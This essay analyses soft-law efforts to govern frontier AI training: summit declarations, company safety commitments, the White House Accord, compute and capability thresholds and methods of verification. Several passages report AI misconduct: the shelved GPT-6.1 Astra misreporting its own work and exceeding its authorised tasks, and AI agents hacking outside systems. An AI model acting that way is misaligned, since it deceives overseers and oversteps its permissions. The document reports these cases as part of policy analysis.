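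At its February 2025 summit, France widened the agenda to include access to AI, jobs and energy use. China and India signed the summit's declaration, according to a list published by the Prime Minister of Canada, but the United States and Britain refused. The British government complained that the declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security. US Vice President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation in his speech at the summit.

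The United States rejoined the signatories in New Delhi in February 2026, when more than 80 countries endorsed a declaration on spreading the benefits of AI through voluntary schemes.

| Summit | Who endorsed the main text | Main requests | Limit on training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | Joint study of risks, and safety testing by developers | None |
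| Seoul, 2024 | Ten countries and the EU, including the United States but not China | Cooperation on safety science, innovation and inclusion | None |
| Paris, 2025 | About 60 countries and international bodies, including China but not the United States or Britain | Wider access and sustainable, trustworthy AI | None |
| New Delhi, 2026 | More than 80 countries, including the United States and China | Voluntary sharing of tools and benefits | None |

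The network of safety institutes is the clearest practical result of these meetings. It has continued through changes of government and a change of name. Signatories of a new Paris text in November 2026 still planned to use it to make test results comparable between countries. But an institute that tests a model with the developer's cooperation has no power to stop a training run.

### What the companies promised in Seoul

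Sixteen companies signed a separate text in Seoul, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and China's Zhipu AI. Each company promised to assess the severe risks of its frontier models before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. Each also promised to set thresholds at which those risks would be intolerable unless reduced, and to explain which safeguards would keep the risks below those thresholds. If no safeguards could keep a model's risks below the thresholds, the company would not develop or deploy it at all.

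Suppose a company sets its threshold as a model that could substantially help an untrained person make a known biological weapon. Testers find that a new model can do this. The company adds filters to block such requests, and the testers try to get past them. If the testers can't, the company can release the model. If they can, and no other safeguard works, the company has promised not to release the model and, in the extreme case, to stop developing it.

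The Seoul text comes closer to a safety-conditioned prohibition than any other international text the leading developers have signed. Its condition for lifting the restriction is practical because engineers can build and test better safeguards, much as biologists bred weaker bacteria after Asilomar. However, the National Institutes of Health certified those bacteria, whereas an AI company sets its own threshold, runs the tests and judges the results. The Seoul text recommends input from outsiders, such as the company's home government, but only "as appropriate".

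The promise not to "develop" a dangerous model is also less preventive than it sounds. A company usually learns that a model has crossed a capability threshold by testing it, after much of the training is over. Stopping then keeps the model from becoming more capable, but the company still has the weights.

### Did the companies keep their word?

The easiest promise to check was that each company would publish a safety framework setting out its thresholds and procedures before the Paris summit of February 2025. The evaluation group METR later counted published frameworks from 12 of the 20 signatories. One of them, xAI, at first published only a draft, then missed its own May deadline for a final version.

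The most detailed scoring study covers earlier promises that the Biden administration obtained from AI companies in 2023. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani broke eight commitments into specific criteria and scored 16 companies on their public disclosures. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was only a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

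These scores measure disclosure as well as conduct. A company that guarded its weights well but published nothing about it would score zero, though it might have good reason to keep its defences secret from thieves. But outsiders can hardly credit a company with keeping a promise if it gives them no evidence. The score for weight security is especially worrying because the risk of theft is one of the main reasons to regulate training rather than release.

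It is also hard to tell how much the promises changed what companies did. FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here* noted that companies might have done the same work without the White House pledge. Some reported progress, including Google in 2023 and Salesforce in 2024. After Donald Trump won the 2024 election, FedScoop asked the 16 signatories whether they would keep their promises to the outgoing administration. Only some said they would, and Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment.

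Several companies have also departed from their commitments or loosened them. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 but published safety information about it only weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians then accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments, though the company said it was honouring them. OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025 so that it could relax some requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

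In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures were not ready for them. It dropped that unilateral pledge in February 2026. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that such promises made little sense while competitors were "blazing ahead". Under the new policy, Anthropic would consider a delay if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

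Kaplan's argument is reasonable, since a careful developer that stops alone may hand its position to a less careful one, but it applies to almost any company at almost any time. The Seoul promise was supposed to help with this problem because competitors were making it together. It didn't reassure them enough, probably because each company wrote its own thresholds and had no reliable way to check on the others.

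### The release that OpenAI cancelled

A company's own tests can still lead it to withhold a model. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October and build into ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the company's testers had seen more deceptive behaviour than in the previous model. In some tests, Astra did not accurately disclose what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without asking for further instructions.

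NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* adds that the model had improved in other ways, such as being less likely to give up when a task became hard. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, described a trade-off and said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and telling users about its work. OpenAI gave up a more persistent product shortly before its annual developer conference, which is better evidence of restraint than a published framework.

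The decision's connection to soft law appears limited. Jain cited the company's own standards, and none of the reports mentions the Seoul commitments. The cancellation also came after Astra had been trained, so it restricted only access to the model. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credited OpenAI for the decision but argued that a private company should not be responsible for deciding whether to release a potentially dangerous product. News that broke the same day supported his point. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. OpenAI had heeded one set of warnings and apparently ignored another,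 and no outside authority had a say in either decision.

### The Call for Control

By then governments had also responded to the hacking. On 21 September 2026, as leaders gathered in New York for the UN General Assembly, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of the Republic of Finland. Its first 22 signatories came from 20 countries and the European Commission, and included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa.

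They asked companies for transparent safety protocols that include mandatory testing before deployment and enough access for independent evaluators. They asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

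The leaders asked for testing before deployment, so a company could comply and still train any model it liked. They did not ask for a slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. The proposed institution comes closer to governing development, since a model might cross a threshold while still in the laboratory, but the institution would only call a meeting. Hindustan Times (2026) notes that the signatories neither defined the thresholds nor established an agency or a mandatory testing regime, so their call for "mandatory" testing is a request for others to legislate.

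The United States and China, whose companies train most of the leading models, did not sign the statement. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists Britain, France, Japan and India as absent too. The statement stayed open to other leaders, and Stanciuc counted 21 countries a day after the launch, which may mean one more had joined.

Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights group in Berlin, argued that a global agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on as before. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he urged the European Union and the United States to enforce their existing laws, including those against computer hacking, and to threaten executives with prison. This would address harms that those laws cover, but it would help less when no law has been broken and nobody can be sure of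 controlling a model.

### The United Nations and the two leading powers

The UN has given AI more attention than it gave human cloning after 2005, but has no more authority to compel anyone. Its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a brief on losing control of AI on the day of the Call. The panel concluded that the usual safety methods were failing because safeguards had not kept pace with capabilities. According to Lianhe Zaobao's *20多国发联合声明 吁对前沿AI设具约束力安全措施*, the panel drew this conclusion from July's break-in at Hugging Face, where it also found that basic cybersecurity had been neglected.

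The panel recommended several layers of protection, as in aviation and nuclear power, including limits on the tools AI agents can use, records of their activity and a way to cut them off. It did not predict that humans would eventually lose control. One member, Joelle Barral of Google DeepMind, said that stirring up fear did no good and that scientists should work out what they can and cannot know. WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026) reports that Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed both the brief and the Call, and encouraged AI laboratories to engage with the panel.

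*World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) describes the rest of the week. On Tuesday Guterres called for "responsible pacing" of AI, and President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it. On Wednesday Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face briefed the Security Council and asked for common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents. Unlike the General Assembly, the Council can bind states, but the United States and China can each veto its resolutions. Aguirre, who heads the campaign group Future of Life Institute, wanted governments to go much further and license AI companies before they develop new systems.

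The United States had already voted against the panel's 40 members in February 2026, when the General Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2. Days before the September meeting, Trump vowed not to allow the "destruction" of the AI industry, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026). His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, blamed the Hugging Face incident on the company's management rather than on a group of AI agents.

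The United States has objected to international oversight of its companies, but the Trump administration does use international soft law when it serves American aims. In November it joined nine partners, including Japan, India and Britain, in a declaration on securing AI supply chains. Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) reports that they also agreed to set up working groups on AI innovation and adoption.

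China's stated position is nearly the opposite. In its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, it backed a role for the UN, said every country has an equal right to develop AI and opposed exclusive blocs. In 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation. This position fits China's interests, since American export controls restrict its access to advanced chips and a UN body would give it more influence than a group of American allies. But China did not sign the Call, which also proposed building on UN mechanisms, so its support for the UN may not extend to outside checks on Chinese models.

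Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes the two countries as moving further apart. Even so, on 20 September their economic officials discussed a channel for raising concerns about AI and pledged further talks on safety. Such a channel would not restrict either country, but it might help each learn something about what the other was doing, which no declaration has achieved.

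### The White House Accord

A week after rejecting international governance, Trump signed a voluntary agreement with six companies. The leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, along with OpenAI's president, put their names to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the term Trump has ordered federal agencies to use for AI in general. Infosecurity Magazine sets out the four layers of control:

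1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensures that they do not hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that problems are fixed.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and ensures that the company acts on them.

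The accord is American rather than international, but it covers more of the leading developers than the declarations other governments signed that autumn, and it explicitly applies to training. It does not limit what a company may train or require the company to stop if monitoring finds a serious problem that it cannot fix, and in that respect it is weaker than what the companies had promised in Seoul.

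The accord has no penalties, and NDTV Profit (2026) points out that it doesn't specify who will choose the external auditors or what standards they will apply. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Amodei described it as only a start, while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as companies accepting responsibility for safety.

According to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, the companies were already taking or had previously promised some of these steps. Shri Narayanan, an engineer at the University of Southern California, thought the accord was meant to balance regulation with room to innovate, including on safety. His colleague Robin Jia was sceptical of trusting self-policing so much, given the recent hacking. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society, argued that only legal liability, regulation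 and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks.

The accord became more specific on 3 December, when officials met the six companies and announced dates. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* gives two deadlines:

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will introduce its controls.
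- By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls in place, and "will aim to" have its board committee meet to review compliance.

These dates make the accord easier to check than any of the summit declarations, because a company either will or won't have hired an auditor by the new year. Judging the audit's quality will be much harder. An auditor selected by the company, working to standards the company helped write, may have little reason to report that the controls have failed. A bad report could still embarrass the company, but only if somebody publishes it, and the accord sends the auditors' findings to the board.

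### The Paris Call of November 2026

President Emmanuel Macron of France had not signed the Call for Control, but on 9 November he hosted a meeting that produced another text, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Six governments and ten companies signed it, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. Five of the six governments had already backed the Call for Control, so the new text mainly added the support of France and the companies. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, Bessent took part in the discussion but the United States did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta.

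The signatories agreed to create a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format. This would make companies easier to compare, since each now chooses its own tests. In the version published as the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), they also commit to strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise "across the model lifecycle". That phrase is broad enough to include training, but the commitment has no effect on training in a country whose authorities have not set or recognised a standard for it.

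The published French version, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), lists verification among the areas that urgently need results, while the Canadian version has a similar list without it. Neither specifies who would do the verifying. According to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), developers also agreed to provide ways of interrupting their models, but the French presidency announced no timetable or sanctions. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the text lacked effective means of enforcement.

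Governments that want more control over AI also want more of its benefits, and those that depend on foreign companies for their best models have to be careful about how much they demand of those companies. At the G7 summit in June, leaders promised to coordinate more closely on frontier AI, and Macron hoped to broaden access to the leading American models, including Anthropic's Mythos (Stargardter, in *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*). Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to broker a global AI agreement during his country's G20 presidency in 2027. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported technical exchanges but stressed that states could supervise models in different ways.

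### What has passed into binding law

The OECD's definition of an AI system is the clearest example of soft law on AI becoming binding. The OECD revised it in November 2023, while European lawmakers were completing the AI Act, and the Act's final wording is almost the same. Both definitions describe a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. The Council of Europe's AI treaty uses a very similar definition. Governments could easily adopt this wording because it imposed no duties until they added them.

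California's SB 53, passed in 2025, also made the safety frameworks that companies promised in Seoul a legal requirement. Large frontier developers must publish a framework and follow it. The state's attorney general can sue those that don't, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. The legislature noted that major developers had already adopted frameworks voluntarily but that their reporting was uneven. The law does not prevent a developer from writing a lenient framework or require it to stop training a dangerous model.

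The European Union has come closer to enforcing the promise itself. Its AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and a code of practice published in July 2025 describes one way to comply. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter agree to continue developing a model, or to put it on the market, only if they judge its risks acceptable. This closely resembles the Seoul promise not to develop or deploy, but here a regulator can question the company's judgement. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while xAI signed only the safety chapter.

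Meta refused to sign the code, which is voluntary. If it sells such models in Europe, it still has to comply with the Act by other means, and the Act allows fines of up to 3% of a provider's worldwide turnover. A company that trains a model elsewhere and keeps it for internal use may escape these duties, since they depend mainly on placing a model on the European market.

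## How a training run differs from a laboratory procedure

UNESCO's working group on cloning looked for an act narrow enough to ban and chose the transfer of a manipulated embryo to a womb. Anyone who wants to restrict AI training needs an equally definite act, which is hard to find. An embryo transfer happens at a known moment, but it is hard to say exactly when a training run begins. Training also produces a file that people can copy and keep improving, which they cannot do with a child born from a transfer. Training is easier to govern in one respect, because it needs scarce chips and large buildings that outsiders can find.

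### When the act begins and what it produces

An embryo transfer takes a few minutes. One doctor performs it on one patient, the clinic records the date, and nobody can do it gradually. Legislators can therefore define exactly what doctors must not do, and a court can establish whether a particular doctor did it.

A training run also has a start, when an engineer launches a program. But engineers first train many smaller models to try out methods, and they may stop the main run, change its settings and restart it from a saved copy. Post-training follows, and the company can later resume pre-training on the same model with new data. If a rule forbade starting a run above a certain size, a company could extend an old run instead and argue that it had not started a new one.

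The result of an embryo transfer is also easier to recognise than that of a training run. A DNA test, like the one Clonaid refused, would show whether a child is a clone. A trained model is a file of numbers, and nobody can tell by reading them whether the model could help someone make a weapon. Developers have to test it, and a test shows only how the model behaved with the questions and tools the testers gave it. Other testers may later find an ability the first ones missed.

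### Copies and later improvements

Someone who wanted a second cloned child would have to repeat the procedure, with the same poor odds, whereas a company can copy a trained model for almost nothing. The weights of a model with 500 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, take up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A clinic starts no more pregnancies once it stops transferring embryos, but a company can keep copying its existing models after it stops training new ones.

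A clinic's work on an embryo ends with the transfer, whereas developers go on improving a model long after pre-training. According to figures OpenAI published in November 2026, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, were about equally good at predicting text before any post-training. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and from reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering.

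### Equipment that outsiders can see

Outsiders learned of He Jiankui's experiment only after the twins' birth. Until then it looked like ordinary fertility treatment, which clinics worldwide offer with equipment that fits in a few rooms. The equipment for a large training run is much harder to hide, and very few companies can supply it. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest chip patterns, and TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures most of the advanced chips.

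Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, found that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while each of the sensitive nuclear goods under export controls has six to 59 manufacturers. Regulators could therefore concentrate on five to ten large developers. If the trends of 2024 continued, he wrote, a training run in 2030 could need tens of millions of chips and five gigawatts of electricity, as much as a city of a million people uses. He added that his proposals would make much less sense if better algorithms or dispersed training weakened the link between compute and capability.

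Outsiders can see a data center but not what its chips are doing. In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had postponed the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see the new one, and that Anthropic alone decides when its preparations are good enough to begin. It still accepts that something was delayed, because Anthropic also told investors so in a stock-market filing, where a false statement carries legal risk. A pledge to postpone embryo transfers would be at least as hard to check from outside, but a nurse or a patient would know if a clinic broke it.

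### Counting the compute

Training has no natural boundary like an embryo transfer, so lawmakers have set one using compute thresholds. A compute threshold is the number of FLOP, or single arithmetic operations, above which a rule applies to a model or training run. Belfield concedes that a rule about dangerous abilities would be more direct, but developers often learn what a model can do only after training or even releasing it. They do, however, know roughly how much compute they will use before they start. A threshold also exempts small developers, because only a few companies can afford enough compute to cross it.

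A simple formula gives a good estimate for pre-training:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × word-pieces

The parameters are the model's weights, and the word-pieces are the short fragments a program splits the training text into. For each word-piece, each weight takes part in about six operations. Two, a multiplication and an addition, help produce the model's prediction, and the other four or so are used to work out how to adjust the weight. Many recent models use only some of their weights for each word-piece. For these models, the formula counts only the weights in use.

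Suppose a company trains a model with 500 billion parameters on 33 trillion word-pieces. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each word-piece, so the run requires about 10²⁶ operations (FLOP). If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 30,000 chips together perform 1.2 × 10¹⁹ a second and finish the run in about 96 days. This rate is lower than the chips' advertised speed because they spend part of their time waiting for data.

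The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", its term for serious harm on a large scale, if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. California's SB 53 applies to models above 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold also used in New York's RAISE Act and in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked. A developer that crosses one of these thresholds may continue training but takes on duties, such as assessing risks or publishing a safety framework.

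The company in the example would be far above the European threshold but just below the Californian one. California counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original run, so even 2% more compute in post-training would make the model subject to SB 53. This is sensible, because a developer cannot stay below the threshold by dividing the work into stages. It also means a regulator needs the company's records, since nobody can work out the total compute from the finished weights.

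### How better methods wear a threshold down

A fixed compute threshold gradually stops covering the models it was written for, because algorithmic efficiency, the capability that a given amount of compute yields, keeps rising. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that the compute needed to match a famous early system for recognising objects in photographs fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019, halving every 16 months.

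Progress on general-purpose models appears to be much faster. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated the gain at about sixfold a year, so the compute needed for a given capability halves in less than five months. At that rate, the company's rivals could match its model with far fewer chips of the same type, each time in a run of 96 days:

| Time since the original run | FLOP for the same capability | Chips needed |
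|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁶ | 30,000 |
| One year | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 5,000 |
| Two years | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | About 830 |
| Three years | 4.6 × 10²³ | About 140 |

After two years, a capability that once required a run at California's threshold would need less than a third of the European threshold. Faster chips would reduce the number further.

The sixfold figure is an average from test scores, and it will not hold equally for every ability. Some of the gain may also depend on earlier, larger models, since developers train small models on their outputs. But the rate may be too low for 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that OpenAI's base models, which have had no post-training, have improved at predicting text about seven times faster since February 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. Better methods may explain much of this acceleration, though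 larger training runs could too, and thezvi notes that OpenAI measured it on a small amount of text.

On 4 December 2026, Kaplan (2026) disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that Anthropic had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. Outside estimates had typically been much higher. Kaplan wrote that recent progress had come mainly from better algorithms, although he still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. On these numbers, most of the year's Claude models were below the threshold at which California's law treats a model as frontier AI, which is direct evidence that compute thresholds are becoming a less reliable way to identify frontier models.

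IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, a Chinese news report, reports Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish's view that a regulatory threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs misses some capable models, and that relying on it left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most rivals because he believes it trains models more efficiently. The recommendation is therefore not obviously self-serving. But if training efficiency improves sixfold a year, lowering the threshold tenfold offsets only about 15 months of progress.

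*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum post from the next day, called the disclosure really bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring compute, because clusters too small to monitor may soon be large enough to be dangerous. Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic had said "most" of its models, so its largest ones may well have used more than 10²⁶. He thought the important question was how much compute the more dangerous abilities require, and he guessed that a model as capable as Anthropic's strongest would still need about 10²⁶ even with the newest methods. If he is right, a low threshold could still be of some use, but lawmakers would have to keep lowering it.

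*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) notes that the European Commission can revise the AI Act's compute threshold, and add other benchmarks, without a full vote in Parliament. The drafters of a voluntary declaration would need to give someone the same power, or the signatories would have to renegotiate the threshold every year or so.

### The 14-day limit on growing embryos

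Biology has a much older rule based on a number. In 1984 a British committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock proposed that scientists should not grow a human embryo in the laboratory for more than 14 days. At about that point a line of cells called the primitive streak appears, and the embryo can no longer split into twins. Parliament made the limit law in 1990, and many other countries adopted it. People who disagreed about the moral status of an embryo could still agree on whether an experiment had passed the limit.

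For three decades the 14-day limit had almost no effect on research, because nobody could keep an embryo alive in a dish for that long. In 2016 teams in Cambridge and New York reached 12 to 13 days and stopped because of the rule. Scientists soon began to question it because they wanted to study the following two weeks, when many miscarriages and birth defects begin. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research removed growing embryos past 14 days from its list of prohibited work and called for public discussion, and in 2024 Britain's fertility regulator backed an extension to 28 days. Opponents suspect that if the limit is extended as soon as it becomes inconvenient, it will be extended again.

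The threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP had a similar start. It was above any known training run when officials chose it in 2023, and GPT-4 had used about a fifth as much. Accepting it therefore required little of developers, so their early acceptance is weak evidence that they would respect a real cap at the same level. A large advantage of the embryo limit is that its number can stay fixed, because a human embryo reaches roughly the same stage on day 14 every year. Developers can train a more capable model with 10²⁶ FLOP each year, so a government has to change the threshold to hold an AI rule steady.

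### Rules based on what a model can do

A capability threshold applies a rule to models whose measured ability exceeds a set level, regardless of how much compute was used to train them. For example, a rule might forbid further training of any model that can copy itself to an outside server without help in more than one attempt in 20. Such a rule addresses the actual worry more directly than a limit on the number of operations, and it does not become less effective as training becomes more efficient. However, it requires someone to measure the ability, which is possible only after the model exists.

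This problem is worst when a law bans an outcome. Some campaigners want to prohibit artificial general intelligence, defining it as any AI that could lead to human extinction. *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, an essay from September 2025, objects that a court could establish that a system met this definition only after the disaster. Other laws avoid the problem by punishing an earlier and more ordinary failure. Under European data protection law, a company can be fined for poor security even if nobody has broken in, and American exporters commit an offence if they supply restricted software without a licence, whatever they intended.

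The essay's main model is nuclear arms control, where states count material instead of predicting wars. Inspectors treat eight kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium as a significant quantity. The essay argues that the equivalent for AI would be a list of abilities, such as replicating without help, acquiring resources on a large scale or deceiving people systematically. It warns that if specialists do not write that list, politicians will fall back on compute caps, and company lawyers will find ways around them. Lawyers could also get around a list of abilities, for instance by disputing whether a model's deception was "systematic".

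Nuclear controls are an imperfect comparison because an inspector can weigh plutonium before anyone builds a bomb, whereas nobody can measure an ability until a developer has trained a model that has it. A capability threshold therefore applies later than a compute threshold, but earlier than a ban on causing catastrophe. American rules on dangerous virus research try to avoid the same difficulty by relying on predictions of what an experiment will produce, which leads to arguments over forecasts. AI developers can also test a model repeatedly during training and stop when it gets close to the threshold. This works if the tests are good and ability grows gradually between them.

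Al Ramiah and colleagues, one of whom belongs to the campaign group PauseAI, think that tests should not trigger a halt, because testers look for dangers they already know about. They would keep a compute threshold as the trigger, so that the halt would still apply before training. Officials would lower the threshold whenever broad ability tests showed that a model matched an earlier one with less compute. Al Ramiah and colleagues admit that nobody has settled which tests to use or how large a safety margin to allow.

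Because individual tests soon become too easy, Ho and colleagues combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale, which could serve as such a yardstick. Each model has a capability, *C*, and each test has a difficulty, *D*, and a slope, *α*. The predicted score is σ(*α*(*C* − *D*)), where σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should get 50%. With a slope of 1, a model one unit above the difficulty should get about 73%.

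On this scale GPT-5 scored about 2.65, and the best models were improving by 0.55 units a year, so a threshold at 3.2 would have been about a year ahead of GPT-5 at its release. But one number cannot describe every kind of ability. Claude models did better on a programming test than their overall scores predicted. Similarly, a model with a mediocre overall score could be unusually good at virology, and a rule based only on that score would not apply to it.

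### Limits on pre-training loss

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested also using pre-training loss, which measures how badly a base model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. Developers would agree on common limits based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to pass each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Loss is useful for this because, unlike most abilities, developers can track it during the run and forecast it beforehand.

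Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures but argued that loss would not be enough, because reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without changing the base model's loss. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives his comparison of four OpenAI models, scored on Anthropic's version of a capability index that uses the method of Ho and colleagues.

| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
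|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Kaplan also expects developers to manipulate the measure once anything depends on it. A limit on pre-training alone could push them towards more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores.

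He would instead combine several measures, including capability scores after training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and outside auditors working inside the company. Developers would also wait before using a new model internally to build its successor. The combination is harder to evade than any single number but also harder to write into a short declaration. Anthropic has an interest here too, since it has marketed itself on careful evaluation and would find such rules easier to meet than some competitors would.

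### How others could check

Verification would have to show that nobody had carried out a forbidden run, which is harder than showing that somebody had. Suppose several countries promised to allow no run above 10²⁶ FLOP. Four methods could help them check on one another:

- Chip registers: manufacturers record each advanced chip and its buyer, and owners report resales. Because so few companies make the chips, officials could start with a handful of factories.
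- Power data: if each chip draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling, the 30,000 chips in the earlier example need 42 megawatts, as much as about 35,000 American homes. Grid records or satellite pictures would probably reveal the site.
- Inspection: visitors count the chips, compare them with the register and look for tampering.
- Workload checks: monitoring equipment or auditors establish roughly what the chips are doing.

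The first three methods can establish that a country has the means for a forbidden run, but they cannot distinguish training from serving customers, which also keeps large data centres running day and night. Belfield describes one kind of workload check that would send mathematical challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that failed to answer in time might be busy with an undeclared run. The check would reveal nothing to the auditor about the company's data. However, the owner could say that the chip was serving customers. Reinforcement learning makes this claim harder to refute, because much of it consists of a model attempting tasks, which looks much like ordinary use.

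Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, graded methods for monitoring and restricting AI development by how ready they were. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours a halt, so they have no reason to exaggerate the obstacles. They saw no technical hurdle to tracking chip shipments, inspecting data centres or monitoring them continuously. Software that monitors workloads, controls built into hardware, and location tracking built into chips all received the lowest grade, meaning that no working prototype existed or that important details remained undefined. Most of the plans for a halt that they examined relied on at least some methods with that grade.

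A promise to slow AI research without stopping it would be harder still to check, because an inspector would have to know what a project was for as well as how many chips it used. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) try to define which uses of compute make models more capable, so that companies could limit those and continue with safety work. They want a definition that still works when companies relabel their projects to escape it, so they would rather count some harmless work as capability research than miss work that speeds up progress.

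Under soft law, inspectors can enter only if the company or its government lets them in. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* announces a plan to invite evaluators from several outside organisations to work inside the company, with about the same access as its own risk assessors. They would monitor figures such as how the company divides its compute. This would answer part of Tech Trenches' complaint, because someone outside the company's management could see whether a run had started. But the company can withdraw the invitation, and rivals that don't invite evaluators remain as hard to check as before.

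### What the checks would miss

A developer could make a run harder to detect by spreading it over several sites. Ten data centres with 3,000 chips each would draw about four megawatts apiece and would be less conspicuous than the 42-megawatt site. They would have to exchange large amounts of data over slower connections, so the run would take longer or need new methods. Training methods that need fewer chips also make a run easier to hide, even at a single site. Once 830 chips were enough, the whole run would draw little more than one megawatt.

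Further training of an existing model may need even less, and anyone who has the weights can attempt it. Once a company has published the weights, officials have no central place to look. The altered copy of Evo 2, the model trained on genetic sequences, is a small example. Barnett and colleagues list restrictions on ordinary computers as a possible response, but they give this method their lowest grade for readiness, and it would require surveillance of millions of people's own machines. They also list models that nobody could retrain for dangerous purposes, but that method is not ready either.

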